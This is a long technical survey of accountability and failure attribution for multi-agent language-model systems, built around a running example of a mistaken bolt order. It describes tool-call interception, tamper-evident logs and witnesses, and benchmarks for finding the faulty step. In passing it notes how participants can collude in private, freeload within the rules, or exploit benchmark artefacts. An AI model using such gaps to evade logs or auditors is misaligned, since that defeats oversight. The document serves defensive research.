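Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed record of the decision. The most useful result for an engineer is that Aegis adds little delay. Over 1,000 calls the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so nobody would notice this delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. These figures are good evidence that careful records need not make agents too slow, but weaker evidence about safety, because real attackers are not limited to those 48 attacks and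 the bolt order was not an attack.

In the last experiment, which dealt with missing logs, each agent's text carried a faint statistical pattern, added during generation, that an auditor with the right key could detect later. In groups of four to six agents, this method attributed between 82 and 87 per cent of the text to the correct agent. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21 and 25 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. That may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low to justify billing anyone for 9,504 euros. The method also identifies only who wrote which passage, so it cannot restore a pack size that nobody wrote down, and it works only if someone set it up before the error.

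Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit, in which all five conditions hold on one running system and lead to a verdict. They found that only two of the earlier approaches they compared protected records against undetected changes.

### When the other side disputes the log

So far the company has been reading its own log for its own purposes. Suppose it now asks the supplier of the catalogue agent to share the loss. The company's log shows the message as "24 euros each", but the supplier produces a log that shows "24 euros per box of 100". One of them has altered its log, and each had the opportunity and a reason to do so.

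Provenance often comes from several parties. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), for example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart has to combine records from the newspaper, the company that drew the chart and the government agency that supplied the data. PROV gives all three a common format for their records, but using it doesn't guarantee that any of them is honest.

Digital signatures settle part of the dispute. The catalogue agent signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If the company can produce "24 euros each" with a valid signature, the supplier can hardly deny the message unless it claims that someone stole the key. But signatures on separate messages do not reveal deletions. If the agent had sent a correction a minute later, the company could have deleted it, and the first message would still verify.

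A hash chain makes deletions and changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. In a chain, each fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. Suppose the supplier's log has three entries:

h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ "Question: price of bolts?")

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ "Answer: 24 euros each")

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ "Question: price of washers?")

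H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of text, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Let the three fingerprints be 7c1, a90 and 4fe (real ones are much longer). The supplier now tries to rewrite history:

1. It changes the middle entry to "24 euros per box of 100". The new text gives the fingerprint d35, which does not match the stored a90.
2. It replaces a90 with d35. But 4fe depended on a90, so now the last entry does not match.
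3. It recalculates the last fingerprint and gets 81b. The whole chain is consistent again, and nobody could detect the change from the log alone.
4. The company, however, received the fingerprint 4fe on the day of the purchase. The supplier's log now ends in 81b, so the supplier must have changed something.

Comparing the record with a copy that someone else holds exposes a forgery. If the supplier signed the number 4fe before sending it, the company can also prove to a third party that it did not invent the number.

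The integrity scale that Nian and colleagues use gives 0 to a log with no protection, 1 to one that only allows additions, 2 to a hash chain and 3 to a signed record. A company that signs its own log and keeps every copy could reach level 3 and still rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues do point out a related weakness of late protection, which is that a signature added in March cannot show that nobody altered the record in February.

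A chain becomes clumsy when an outsider wants to check one entry in a very long log, because the check has to run through every later link. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, it works as follows:

1. Hash each entry, which gives the fingerprints a, b, c and d.
2. Hash a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd.
3. Hash ab and cd together to get a single fingerprint, the root, and give a signed copy of it to the other side.

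To prove later that the second entry was in the log, the company shows that entry with a and cd. The other side calculates b from the entry, then ab, then the root, and compares the result with its signed copy. For about a million entries, the proof needs only 20 fingerprints, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The company can also prove what one message contained without showing the supplier the rest of its business.

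All of this preserves a record without making its contents any more accurate.

### Witnesses and replay

Preserving messages is one thing, and deciding whether a participant misbehaved is another. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, built a system that does both for networks whose members do not trust one another. They call each participating computer a node. Every node keeps its own hash-chained log, and a set of other nodes act as its witnesses. The procedure has four parts:

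1. A node that sends a message attaches a signed fingerprint of its log. The receiver enters the message in its own log and returns a signed fingerprint as an acknowledgement. Each side now holds proof of what the other side logged.
2. Nodes pass these fingerprints on to the witnesses. The witnesses ask for the log and check that all the fingerprints belong to a single chain. A node that keeps one log for the company and another for its supplier fails this check.
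3. A witness starts a reference copy of the node's program from a saved state, feeds it the inputs in the log, and compares its outputs with those the node recorded.
4. If the outputs differ, the witness has proof of a fault that any other node can check. If a node refuses to answer, the witnesses mark it as suspected until it does.

The system guarantees completeness and accuracy. Completeness means that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, every correct node will eventually either have proof against the culprit or an accomplice that passed on the effects, or permanently suspect one of them. Accuracy means that nobody can prove a correct node faulty, and that no correct node remains under suspicion forever. Accuracy is probably more valuable to someone facing a false accusation.

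Both assume that messages between correct nodes eventually get through, that each node has a key tied to a unique identity, and that at least one member of the group formed by a node and its witnesses is correct. Credential checks help with provenance by supporting the identity requirement, since exposing a node has little effect if it can return under a new name. Haeberlen and colleagues applied the system to a network file system, an email system and a system for distributing data to many receivers. With full guarantees, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to hundreds of nodes. It can grow much larger if its operators accept a small chance of missing a fault.

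Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that replay cannot detect every fault. A faulty weather station might report a light breeze as a heavy gale, and its log would look fine because the witnesses cannot observe the wind. They also note that users can follow a protocol's rules while defeating its purpose. If a shared storage system lets users declare how much space they contribute, and zero is a valid answer, a freeloader who declares zero breaks no rule.

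Because of either gap, PeerReview could miss the error that put 40,000 bolts on the loading dock. If the supplier's catalogue had listed the price without a pack size, the catalogue agent would have reported bad data accurately. If the agent's program never copied pack sizes, the reference copy would omit them too. In either case, replay would match the log exactly, and PeerReview would find every node correct.

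### A judge who starts from the damage

Another approach starts from the goal that failed. *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposed a general definition of this kind and applied it to contract signing, voting and auctions. *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, a 2015 paper on how causes justify blame, describes how the definition works. Someone first writes rules that link an undesirable result to the participants who may be blamed for it. A judge, which is a procedure and not necessarily a person, then examines a run and gives a verdict. The judge should be fair and complete with respect to those rules.

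Fairness means never blaming an honest participant, which is close to accuracy in PeerReview. Completeness means that when the goal fails, the judge does blame someone as the rules require. Graf, Küsters and Rausch (2022), in *AUC*, write verdicts as logical formulas, which makes it easy to see how much a verdict establishes. With "dis" for "dishonest", two possible verdicts on the disputed price message are:

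dis(supplier) ∨ dis(company)

dis(supplier)

The upper formula means that at least one of the two altered a record, which everybody already knew. This verdict is fair because it is true, but it gives nobody a reason to pay. The lower formula identifies the culprit, a stronger level that Graf and colleagues call individual accountability. Without signed messages, a judge in the bolt dispute could reach only the upper verdict. Voting systems have the same problem. *Dispute Resolution in Voting* (2020) notes that in one analysis of an internet voting system, the judge could not give an unambiguous verdict when a voter claimed that the system had recorded a ballot incorrectly.

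Starting from the damage can reduce the amount of checking needed. PeerReview checks every action against the program, and Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni (2021), in *Accountability and Reconfiguration*, observe that this can be very resource-intensive. They prefer to look only for deviations that cause the system to fail at its task. Starting from the damage also keeps irrelevant misconduct out of the verdict. If the payment agent had used an expired credential, it would have broken a rule, but that would not explain the surplus bolts. *Programs as Actual Causes* (2015) reports that Kuesters and colleagues want verdicts to leave out such deviations, and proposes a definition of cause that would ensure this.

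However, somebody has to write the rules, and the definition assumes they are complete. A company that never considered pack sizes would have no rule about them. So the judge has much the same problem as the spending policy, because it can reliably apply a standard only if someone else supplies it.

### When the node is a language model

PeerReview assumes that a correct node is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs. But language models usually choose each word partly at random. If a witness reruns the catalogue agent and gets a different answer, "24 euros per box of 100", the mismatch does not prove dishonesty, because the agent may have followed its program both times and produced a wrong answer by chance in one of them.

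One remedy is to treat the model's response as an outside input, like a reading from a weather station. The log stores the response, and the witness replays only the ordinary software around the model. The witness could then confirm that the planning agent's software passed on the order exactly as the model wrote it, that the payment matched the order, and that nobody inserted a message on the way. But the witness could not check the model itself, which may well be where the pack size disappeared.

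Another remedy is to store the random numbers and the exact version of the model, so that a rerun gives the same output. This is hard when an outside provider runs the model, because the provider can update or withdraw it. A perfect rerun would reproduce the mistake and prove that this model, given this prompt, produces "24 euros each", which is useful against a supplier who denies it. But it would not show that the answer was acceptable, because the model does not specify what a catalogue agent ought to do.

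The guarantees therefore hold in a weaker form. Signatures, chains and acknowledgements work as before, because they do not depend on how a message was produced. An agent that tells two parties different things about its log still gets caught. But narrower rules, such as "every price message must include a pack size", have to take the place of replay against a complete reference program. A witness can still prove that an agent broke such a rule, and an agent that complied can still prove that it did. Completeness now covers only the rules that somebody thought to write. For everything else, an investigator has to judge which step went wrong, which is considerably less reliable than checking a signature.

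### The cost of keeping everything

A full record of an agent's work includes everything the agent handled, which may be customer data, private messages or business secrets. Nian and colleagues accept that such records can conflict with data protection rules that require organisations to keep as little personal data as possible. They mention selective recording, redaction and encryption as possible solutions, but do not show that any of these leaves a record good enough for an audit.

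Hash chains help somewhat, because the chain can store only a fingerprint of each message while the message itself is kept elsewhere. If the company later deletes a customer's address, the chain still verifies because the fingerprint remains. Short or predictable text needs a random number mixed in, or someone could guess the text and check the guess against the fingerprint. But deletion still destroys evidence. If the company had deleted the catalogue entry to save space, the fingerprint would confirm that there had been an entry without revealing the words "box of 100". Another option is to show sensitive records only to a trusted outside auditor. Graf and colleagues provide for such a judge, for instance in elections where officials cannot publish all the data.

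Storage is a smaller problem, unless careless design makes it a large one. A signed fingerprint in PeerReview takes 156 bytes. Prompts are much bigger, and many agents resend the entire conversation to the model at every step. If each of 100 steps adds one page, storing every prompt in full takes 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 pages, of which only 100 are different. Storing each page once and referring to it by its fingerprint avoids the repetition.

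The company also has to decide how long to keep the record. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for at least months, because a fault can escape detection if the evidence surfaces only after someone has deleted the log. A surplus of bolts, for example, might not be discovered until the annual stocktaking. Legal duties may require the company to keep logs longer.

### Influences that leave no entry

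Even an unlimited record would cover only the channels that somebody chose to record. Künnemann, Garg and Backes point out in *Accountability in the Decentralised-Adversary Setting* that blaming everyone who breaks the rules would require complete information about communication, which nobody has on the internet. For example, the buyer might have telephoned the workshop and heard that "four hundred boxes" would be fine. Two dishonest participants can also agree on a story in private, and PeerReview cannot expose what no correct node observes.

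Less obvious channels can also influence an agent's work. When one agent serves several users from a shared memory, Nian and colleagues note, something it stored for one user can affect its work for another, even without an attacker. In the bolt purchase, a colleague of the buyer might once have told the planning agent that this supplier always quotes prices per piece. If the system did not log reads from that memory, the graph of the purchase would look complete but lack the decisive link. Two agents can also make the same mistake without communicating. If the planning agent and the checking agent run on the same model, their shared training may lead both to read "400 units" as 400 bolts. The record would show an independent check and give no sign that the shared model had made it less independent.

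Souza and colleagues demonstrate a query that retrieves the model's response in order to understand why an agent made a decision. For the bolts, the response might be "The price is 24 euros per bolt and the total is within the limit, so I will place the order." The record can prove that the model produced this sentence, but not that the reasons in it led to the order, since a model can generate a sensible explanation for a choice that depended on something else in its prompt. An investigator could test the explanation by changing the price message to "24 euros per box of 100", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged, and running the planning agent again several times. If it still ordered 400 units, the price message was probably not the reason.

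## Finding the step that went wrong

Replaying a run with one message changed can also show which step made the run fail. Identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure is called failure attribution. A person could do this fairly quickly in the bolts example, which has only five steps. But agent logs often run to fifty or a hundred steps, and reading them takes time and expertise, so researchers have been trying to get language models to do it.

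### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem its usual definition. A run is a sequence of actions, each taken by one agent:

τ = (a₁, a₂, ..., aₙ)

Let Ω(τ) be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let R(τ, t) be the run that results when someone replaces the action at step t with a correct one and lets the agents continue from there. For a failed run, the steps whose correction would have rescued it are:

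C(τ) = {t : Ω(R(τ, t)) = 1}

The decisive error is the earliest step in C(τ), and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

Suppose success means that the company gets 400 bolts at the catalogue price. Correcting any of three steps would have achieved that:

- Step 2: the catalogue agent reports "24 euros per box of 100", and the planning agent orders 4 boxes.
- Step 3: the planning agent orders 4 boxes in spite of the misleading message.
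- Step 4: the checking agent rejects the order with a reason, and the planning agent corrects it.

Step 1 contained no mistake. At step 5 the payment agent could only have refused to pay, which would have saved the money but left the company without bolts. So C(τ) = {2, 3, 4}, and step 2 is decisive, even though a correction at step 4 would also have made the run succeed.

Picking the earliest step is a convention, but it makes sense for debugging because later steps are often reasonable responses to the first mistake. For example, ordering 400 units was reasonable for an agent that had read "24 euros each". However, under this convention the checking agent gets no blame, even though its only task was to catch such orders.

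Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the decisive step, and agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the responsible agent. Agent accuracy is usually higher because an agent may take many steps in a run, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

### Why the last visible error misleads

In the bolt case, the first sign of trouble is a loading dock full of bolts, and the nearest step in the log is the payment, which was correct. A conventional program often stops with an error message close to the fault, but an agent can keep running after a mistake. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

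*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in one quarter, and wrongly answered "North". Some code had failed to run at step 6, and a small model identified this as the error. The actual error was at step 2, where a web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date, but this did not show in the log until step 11.

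A model can similarly blame a warning for an earlier error. In *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, Sun, Li and colleagues describe agents answering a question about the volume of a fish bag in a student paper on feeding dragons. One agent extracted incomplete data from the paper at step 4, and a coordinating agent issued a warning at step 22. A model that read the whole log blamed the warning instead of the incomplete extraction.

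### The 2025 starting point

To measure how well models find the step that went wrong, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The 126 logs from systems designed by an algorithm average fewer than 9 steps, while the other 58, from systems designed by people, average about 50.

Human annotators read each log and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about some logs, and when they disagreed about one of these, they settled the label by discussion. The labels are therefore careful opinions about what would have happened if that step had been corrected. The work was also so expensive that, as Sun and colleagues note, the dataset has no training cases, only test cases.

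Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of asking a language model:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads the log from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

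The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step that went wrong. Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, because the model could compare what all the agents had done. Going step by step worked better for finding the step, and *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* attributes this to models' difficulty in retrieving one detail from a long text.

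Each method has a weakness in the bolt case. A model that goes step by step has to judge "24 euros each" before it has seen how the planning agent interprets it. With binary search, a model that finds the approval at step 4 most suspicious would choose the second half of the log and never return to step 2.

On the short logs, GPT-4o identified the faulty step in 13.5 to 16.6 per cent of cases, depending on which of the three methods it used, when it did not have the correct answer to the task. A rule that always blames the first step, without reading the log, does about as well, at 15.9 per cent, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

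### Narrowing the search, or training a tracer

Experienced programmers use what they know about typical faults to pick out a few suspicious places in a log, and rarely read it from top to bottom. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o do the same in two stages. It first looked for an agent acting outside its role, such as ending the task when only the coordinator may do so, and for a coordinator repeating nearly the same command. It then read the whole log again with those steps flagged and named the step that went wrong.

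Step accuracy rose to 33.3 per cent on the short logs and 27.8 per cent on the long ones, where the best of the three older methods had reached 8.8 per cent. The new method also used fairly few tokens (word fragments), about 25,000 per log, compared with 17,000 for reading everything once and 88,000 for going step by step.

However, a control experiment suggests that the two patterns explain only part of this. When Sun and colleagues flagged random steps instead, GPT-4o still reached 31.7 per cent on the short logs, so choosing the steps well contributed very little there. On the long logs, where people most need help, random flags gave 14.8 per cent, so the choice did matter. Even then, a list of five flagged steps contained the right one only 43 per cent of the time.

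Another approach is to train a model for the task, which requires far more labelled failures than people can annotate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues produced over 2,000 of them automatically, from six agent systems and six sets of tasks:

1. For a failed run, a language model with access to the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system runs again from there.
2. If the run still fails, the model tries the next step. The first correction that leads to success marks the decisive error.
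3. For a successful run, a program corrupts one step. If the run now fails, that step is the decisive error.

They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for naming the right agent and the right step. The step reward was exp(−d²/2) for an answer d steps from the right one, so an answer earned 0.61 if it was one step off and 0.14 if it was two steps off. This partial credit lets the model learn even when it rarely names the exact step.

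When it was not given the correct answer to the task, the trained model reached a step accuracy of 37.3 per cent on the short logs of Who&When and 20.7 per cent on the long ones, up from 5.6 and 3.5 per cent before training. It also outperformed several much larger models, though Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly higher on the short logs, at 38.8 per cent. The trained model's accuracy on its own test set ranged from 18.9 per cent for programming to 57.6 per cent for mathematics.

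### What models reach in late 2026

Newer general-purpose models have overtaken both approaches without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted several of them. The table combines their results with the earlier ones, as step accuracy in per cent:

| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
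|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all at once | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-4o, binary search | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, suspicious steps flagged first | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| AgenTracer-8B, trained for the task | 37.3 | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4 | 35.7 |

Claude Opus 5 had the best results for identifying the agent at fault, with 66.7 per cent on the short logs and 82.1 per cent on the long ones. These results are much better than those from 2025, and probably good enough to help a developer decide which agent's output to read first. But the best model still picks the wrong step in about half of the short logs and three fifths of the long ones.

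The last two rows need some caution. Zheng and colleagues' scores on long logs are all multiples of about 3.57 per cent, which suggests a test set of 28 logs, so each log changes the score by about 3.6 points. Their long logs also average 29 steps, not 50, so part of the improvement may come from easier cases.

Specialised methods have improved too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* finds that published results on the short logs range from 12.5 to 51.6 per cent. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which models how an error spreads from step to step, reports the best step accuracy on both kinds of log among the methods it compares. For all of those methods, though, finding the step is still much harder than finding the agent.

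Who&When Pro is the main successor to the dataset. *ReCast* (2026) describes it as having 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Each run originally succeeded and was kept only if it failed after an error was inserted. The labels therefore come from an experiment rather than an annotator's opinion, and there are enough of them to train on.

Inserted errors can leave traces that reveal where they are. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one such dataset, ALFAgent, the agent's reasoning stops after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7 per cent of the time. A model could score almost perfectly on ALFAgent and still be useless on a real log. *BLADE* (2026) removes the data that would reveal where errors were inserted before it tests on Who&When Pro, which seems a minimum precaution.

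### Information that the answer leaves out

Small models do badly when asked to identify the faulty step in a log, and Zheng and colleagues wanted to find out whether the models lack the information or fail to use it. For seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they recorded the internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that scores each step from those numbers alone, and took the highest-scoring step as the answer.

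The probes did much better than the models' own answers. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the best of three prompting methods found the faulty step 14.3 per cent of the time on short logs, while the probe found it 47.6 per cent of the time. On long logs, the figures were 7.1 and 28.6 per cent.

They also tried to get this information into the answer, with a method they call grafting:

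1. Find the attention heads (components that determine which parts of the text the model draws on) that tend to focus on the faulty step.
2. Find the heads that contribute most to the step number in the model's answer.
3. Let the heads from step 1 vote on a step, and adjust the heads from step 2 so that they favour the winner.

Grafting raised the 7-billion-parameter model to 30.2 per cent on short logs and 10.7 per cent on long ones. It needs labelled logs to find the right heads, but not when it is used on a new failure.

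This is fairly good evidence that prompting understates what small models could do, but weaker evidence that they work out the cause internally. The probe trains on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may partly learn where labelled errors tend to fall or what they tend to look like. The two benchmark audits found such regularities elsewhere. With prompting alone, the best large models also did better than any of these probes. It is unknown whether prompting understates what those models could do too, since outsiders cannot record the activations of a closed model.

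### Judging a diagnosis by whether the repair works

If a diagnosis is right, acting on it should make the run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to every step in a failed run. A language model proposes up to three small corrections for each step, and the system recomputes what follows. A step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. In the bolt case, steps 2, 3 and 4 could all count. Among the corrections that work, the method gives priority to those that change the least text.

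Bonagiri and colleagues repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent) this way. The rate was 52.4 per cent for school mathematics, 44.5 for medical questions that required web searches, 41.2 for programming and 21.9 for a set of hard web questions. For programming, a simpler method in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer repaired 80.3 per cent but made larger changes. Someone who only wants working code would choose the simpler method, but it gives less information about which part was wrong.

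The total may overstate the benefit of the repairs. For the web questions, the researchers had a language model judge whether each corrected run would have succeeded, instead of running the agents again. After checking 30 of these repairs by hand on each of the two benchmarks, they lowered the repair rates to 38.4 and 19.9 per cent. The model that proposed corrections could also see the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on the hard web questions fell by 21 percentage points, so much of the success there may have depended on a hint that a real investigator would not have. In mathematics, the detailed logging lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent, and the repairs brought it back to 88.1.

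A repair rate also leaves out luck. Language models vary from run to run, so a failed agent may succeed on a second try with no correction at all. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this effect with a placebo. They restore the run to the moment before the chosen step, insert the proposed action and let the agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action:

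causal repair = success rate with the correction − success rate with the placebo

The test covered 13 recent models and 62 failures in a simulated online shop, with runs averaging 66 steps. Each model saw the whole failed run and could replace one action. The best, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest 32.3. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and no difference between two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. All 13 models failed to repair the same five runs. GPT-6.1 Sol did worse when it had to change the final action (28.1 points) than when it could choose which action to change (45.2).

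These are the most convincing results on attribution so far, because they depend on what the agents did after the correction and not on an annotator's label. However, the shop is a simulation in which the same action always has the same effect, and Canale and Soulis kept only failures that the agent rarely recovered from by itself. Real failures often don't meet these conditions.

Five models also watched the runs live and could replace one action before it took effect, without being told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 45.2 points' worth of failures afterwards but only 30.6 when watching the same runs live. Three other models did about as well live as afterwards. Skill at explaining an error therefore doesn't guarantee skill at stopping it, although the evidence for this comes from only one model.

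### Is there one decisive step?

Canale and Soulis give an example in which the shop's agent failed to send a customer a complete e-mail about compensation. Seven of the 13 models rewrote the e-mail at step 43, and the run then succeeded five times out of five, compared with once for the placebo. Two others went back to step 34 and had the agent look up an order it had neglected, which worked three times out of five, compared with never for the placebo. Both steps are reasonable answers, but a benchmark with only one label per run would mark one of them wrong. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers.

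The choice between the earliest and the latest such step can change who gets the blame. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, does not insert a correct action at all. His method has the same model decide a step afresh, many times, and measures how often the run still ends badly. Suppose that the catalogue agent omits the pack size half the time. The planning agent always orders wrongly without it and correctly with it, and the checking agent catches one wrong order in five. The results would be:

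| Step decided afresh | Chance of failure | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, price message | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3, order | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4, approval | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5, payment | 1 | 0 |

Rerunning from step 3 shows an improvement even though the planning agent would make the same order every time, because the later steps are also rerun and the checking agent gets another chance. To avoid blaming such steps, Shah picks the latest step with a measurable effect, which is the last point at which a new decision could still have rescued the run. Here that is step 4, while the definition of Zhang, Yin and colleagues gives step 2.

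Both rules are valid. The earliest step is where the wrong information entered, and the latest is where the company had its last chance to stop it. A developer would want to know both. But a statement such as "the checking agent caused the loss" means little without the rule used to reach it. Shah also gives a way to divide the blame when two steps cause a failure only together, a problem that matters more for deciding who should answer for the failure. His methods gave the right results on small artificial examples with known causes, but he did not test them on real failures.

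Sometimes no single step is decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* examined failures on τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, and found that replay could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of them. In the rest, the labelled step was almost always where the agent gave up. An agent that lacks the ability or information to do a task may fail no matter which single action is corrected.

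The diagnoses also vary between runs. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna examine the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in 74 per cent of them. Its average score hardly changed, which is reassuring for someone comparing models but not for a supplier whose product was blamed in a particular case.

### When the run cannot be repeated exactly

Replay depends on restoring the run up to the step in question, and a hosted model may not reproduce it. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, the same prompt can produce different answers. Shah explains that the provider's computers process many customers' requests together, and that the size of the batch changes how tiny rounding errors add up. Some recent models don't let the user set the temperature. In his tests, a model on the company's own machine repeated its answers exactly when it ran with a fixed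 random seed and handled one request at a time.

This is less serious for attribution than it sounds. The company can feed the recorded messages back in up to the changed step, so only the later steps need new answers from the model. Those answers will vary, but the company can run them many times and compare success rates, using a placebo to show what would have happened anyway. This takes more runs and gives a less certain verdict. If the checking agent catches one wrong order in five, five replays will include no catches about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

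The agents' environment can be harder to restore than the model. The supplier may have changed its catalogue page since the purchase, or a tool may store information that was never logged. Canale and Soulis re-execute every recorded action and insert a correction only if every result matches the original exactly. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) likewise puts the question of which reconstructed runs are fit for analysis before any attribution. If the provider has withdrawn the model, a replay with its successor can show whether the error would happen now, but it is poor evidence of what caused the original error.

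### From the faulty step to a fix

A provenance record reduces this work, because a developer only has to test the steps that its links connect to the payment. *AgentTrace* automates this kind of search. It builds a graph of causes from the log, follows it backwards from the visible error and ranks the possible causes in under a second, without using a language model. It reports high accuracy, though it was tested on failures designed to resemble common ones.

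The company could then proceed as follows:

1. It restores the run to the moment before step 2 and connects the payment agent to a fake payment service, so that the test doesn't buy more bolts.
2. It changes the message to "24 euros per box of 100" and lets the agents continue ten times. Suppose they order 4 boxes in nine of the ten runs.
3. It repeats this with the original message. Suppose the checking agent catches the error in two of the ten runs.
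4. The correction has raised the success rate from 20 to 90 per cent, so the missing pack size was very probably the main cause. The one remaining failure shows that the planning agent can go wrong even with a complete price, which deserves a look of its own.

Having explained this purchase, the company can help prevent similar errors by changing the catalogue tool so that every answer must include the unit of sale as a separate field (price 24 euros, unit "box", contents 100). Ordinary software can then reject an answer without that field and calculate that 400 bolts are 4 boxes. Like a spending limit in the payment service, this does not rely on a model following an instruction, and it also protects any other agent that uses the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example of one planning error that causes four visible defects. A developer who repaired each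 defect where it appeared would do four times the work and leave the cause in place.

Some evidence suggests that feeding a diagnosis back to the agents helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three agent systems their trained model's explanation of each failure and let them try again, for up to three rounds. Performance rose by between 4.8 and 14.2 per cent, depending on the system and the tasks. An older method, in which GPT-4.1 criticised the failed attempt, lowered one system's performance by 5.5 per cent. These gains came from further attempts at the same tasks. There is much less evidence on whether a permanent change, such as the new field in the catalogue tool, reduces errors on tasks that nobody has analysed.

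The company can at least check its own change. It should keep the bolt purchase as a test, with the old catalogue entry, the request for 400 bolts and the expected order of 4 boxes for 96 euros, and run it whenever somebody changes a model, a prompt or a tool. Because the agents don't always act the same way, the test should require, say, 19 correct orders out of 20. It also needs a few variations, such as washers in boxes of 50 and a drill sold singly, so that an agent that divides every quantity by 100 doesn't pass.

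## From the faulty step to the responsible party

Once replay has shown that the missing pack size led to the surplus bolts, a developer can fix the catalogue tool, but the finance director still needs to know whom to ask for the 9,504 euros. Failure attribution identifies the catalogue agent only because the method selects the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The checking agent could also have prevented the loss.

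The finance director also judges the outcome by the money, not by whether the company gets its bolts. Refusing to pay would have saved the money, so the payment in step 5 now counts as one of the causes, even though the payment agent made no mistake.

### Where the but-for test fails

Courts often begin with the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Replaying a run with one step changed is one way to apply this test. The bolt loss depended on the price message, the order, the approval and the payment, so steps 2 to 5 all count as causes. Step 1 does too, since there would have been no loss if the buyer had never asked for bolts. The test gives no basis for choosing among the five.

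In other cases the test finds too few. Suppose the planning agent asks two catalogue agents for the price, and both independently report "24 euros each". Either report alone would have made the planning agent order 400 units and led to the same loss, so neither passes the test. Each agent's supplier could truthfully say that the company would have lost the money anyway.

The test also goes wrong when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. Suppose a second planning agent sends the same order a minute after the first agent does, and the seller's system rejects it as a duplicate. Without the first order, the seller would have accepted the second. The first order therefore fails the but-for test, even though it filled the loading dock.

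### Holding some facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of causation that handles both cases. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the modified version that Halpern published in 2015. In plain words, a set of events X caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The events in X and the outcome all happened.
2. There is a set of other facts W, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if the events in X had gone differently while everything in W stayed as it actually was.
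3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

A cause that meets the third condition is minimal. Hana Chockler and Halpern had already proposed a way to grade causes in 2004, and in Du and Chen's version the grade is:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (number of events in X + number of facts in W)

An agent's degree is the highest grade of any minimal cause that includes one of its actions. For the bolts, this gives:

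| Case | Minimal cause | Held fixed | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purchase, each step | That step alone | Nothing | 1/(1 + 0) = 1 |
| Two wrong price reports | Both reports together | Nothing | 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2 for each |
| Duplicate order | The accepted order | The rejection of the other order | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |

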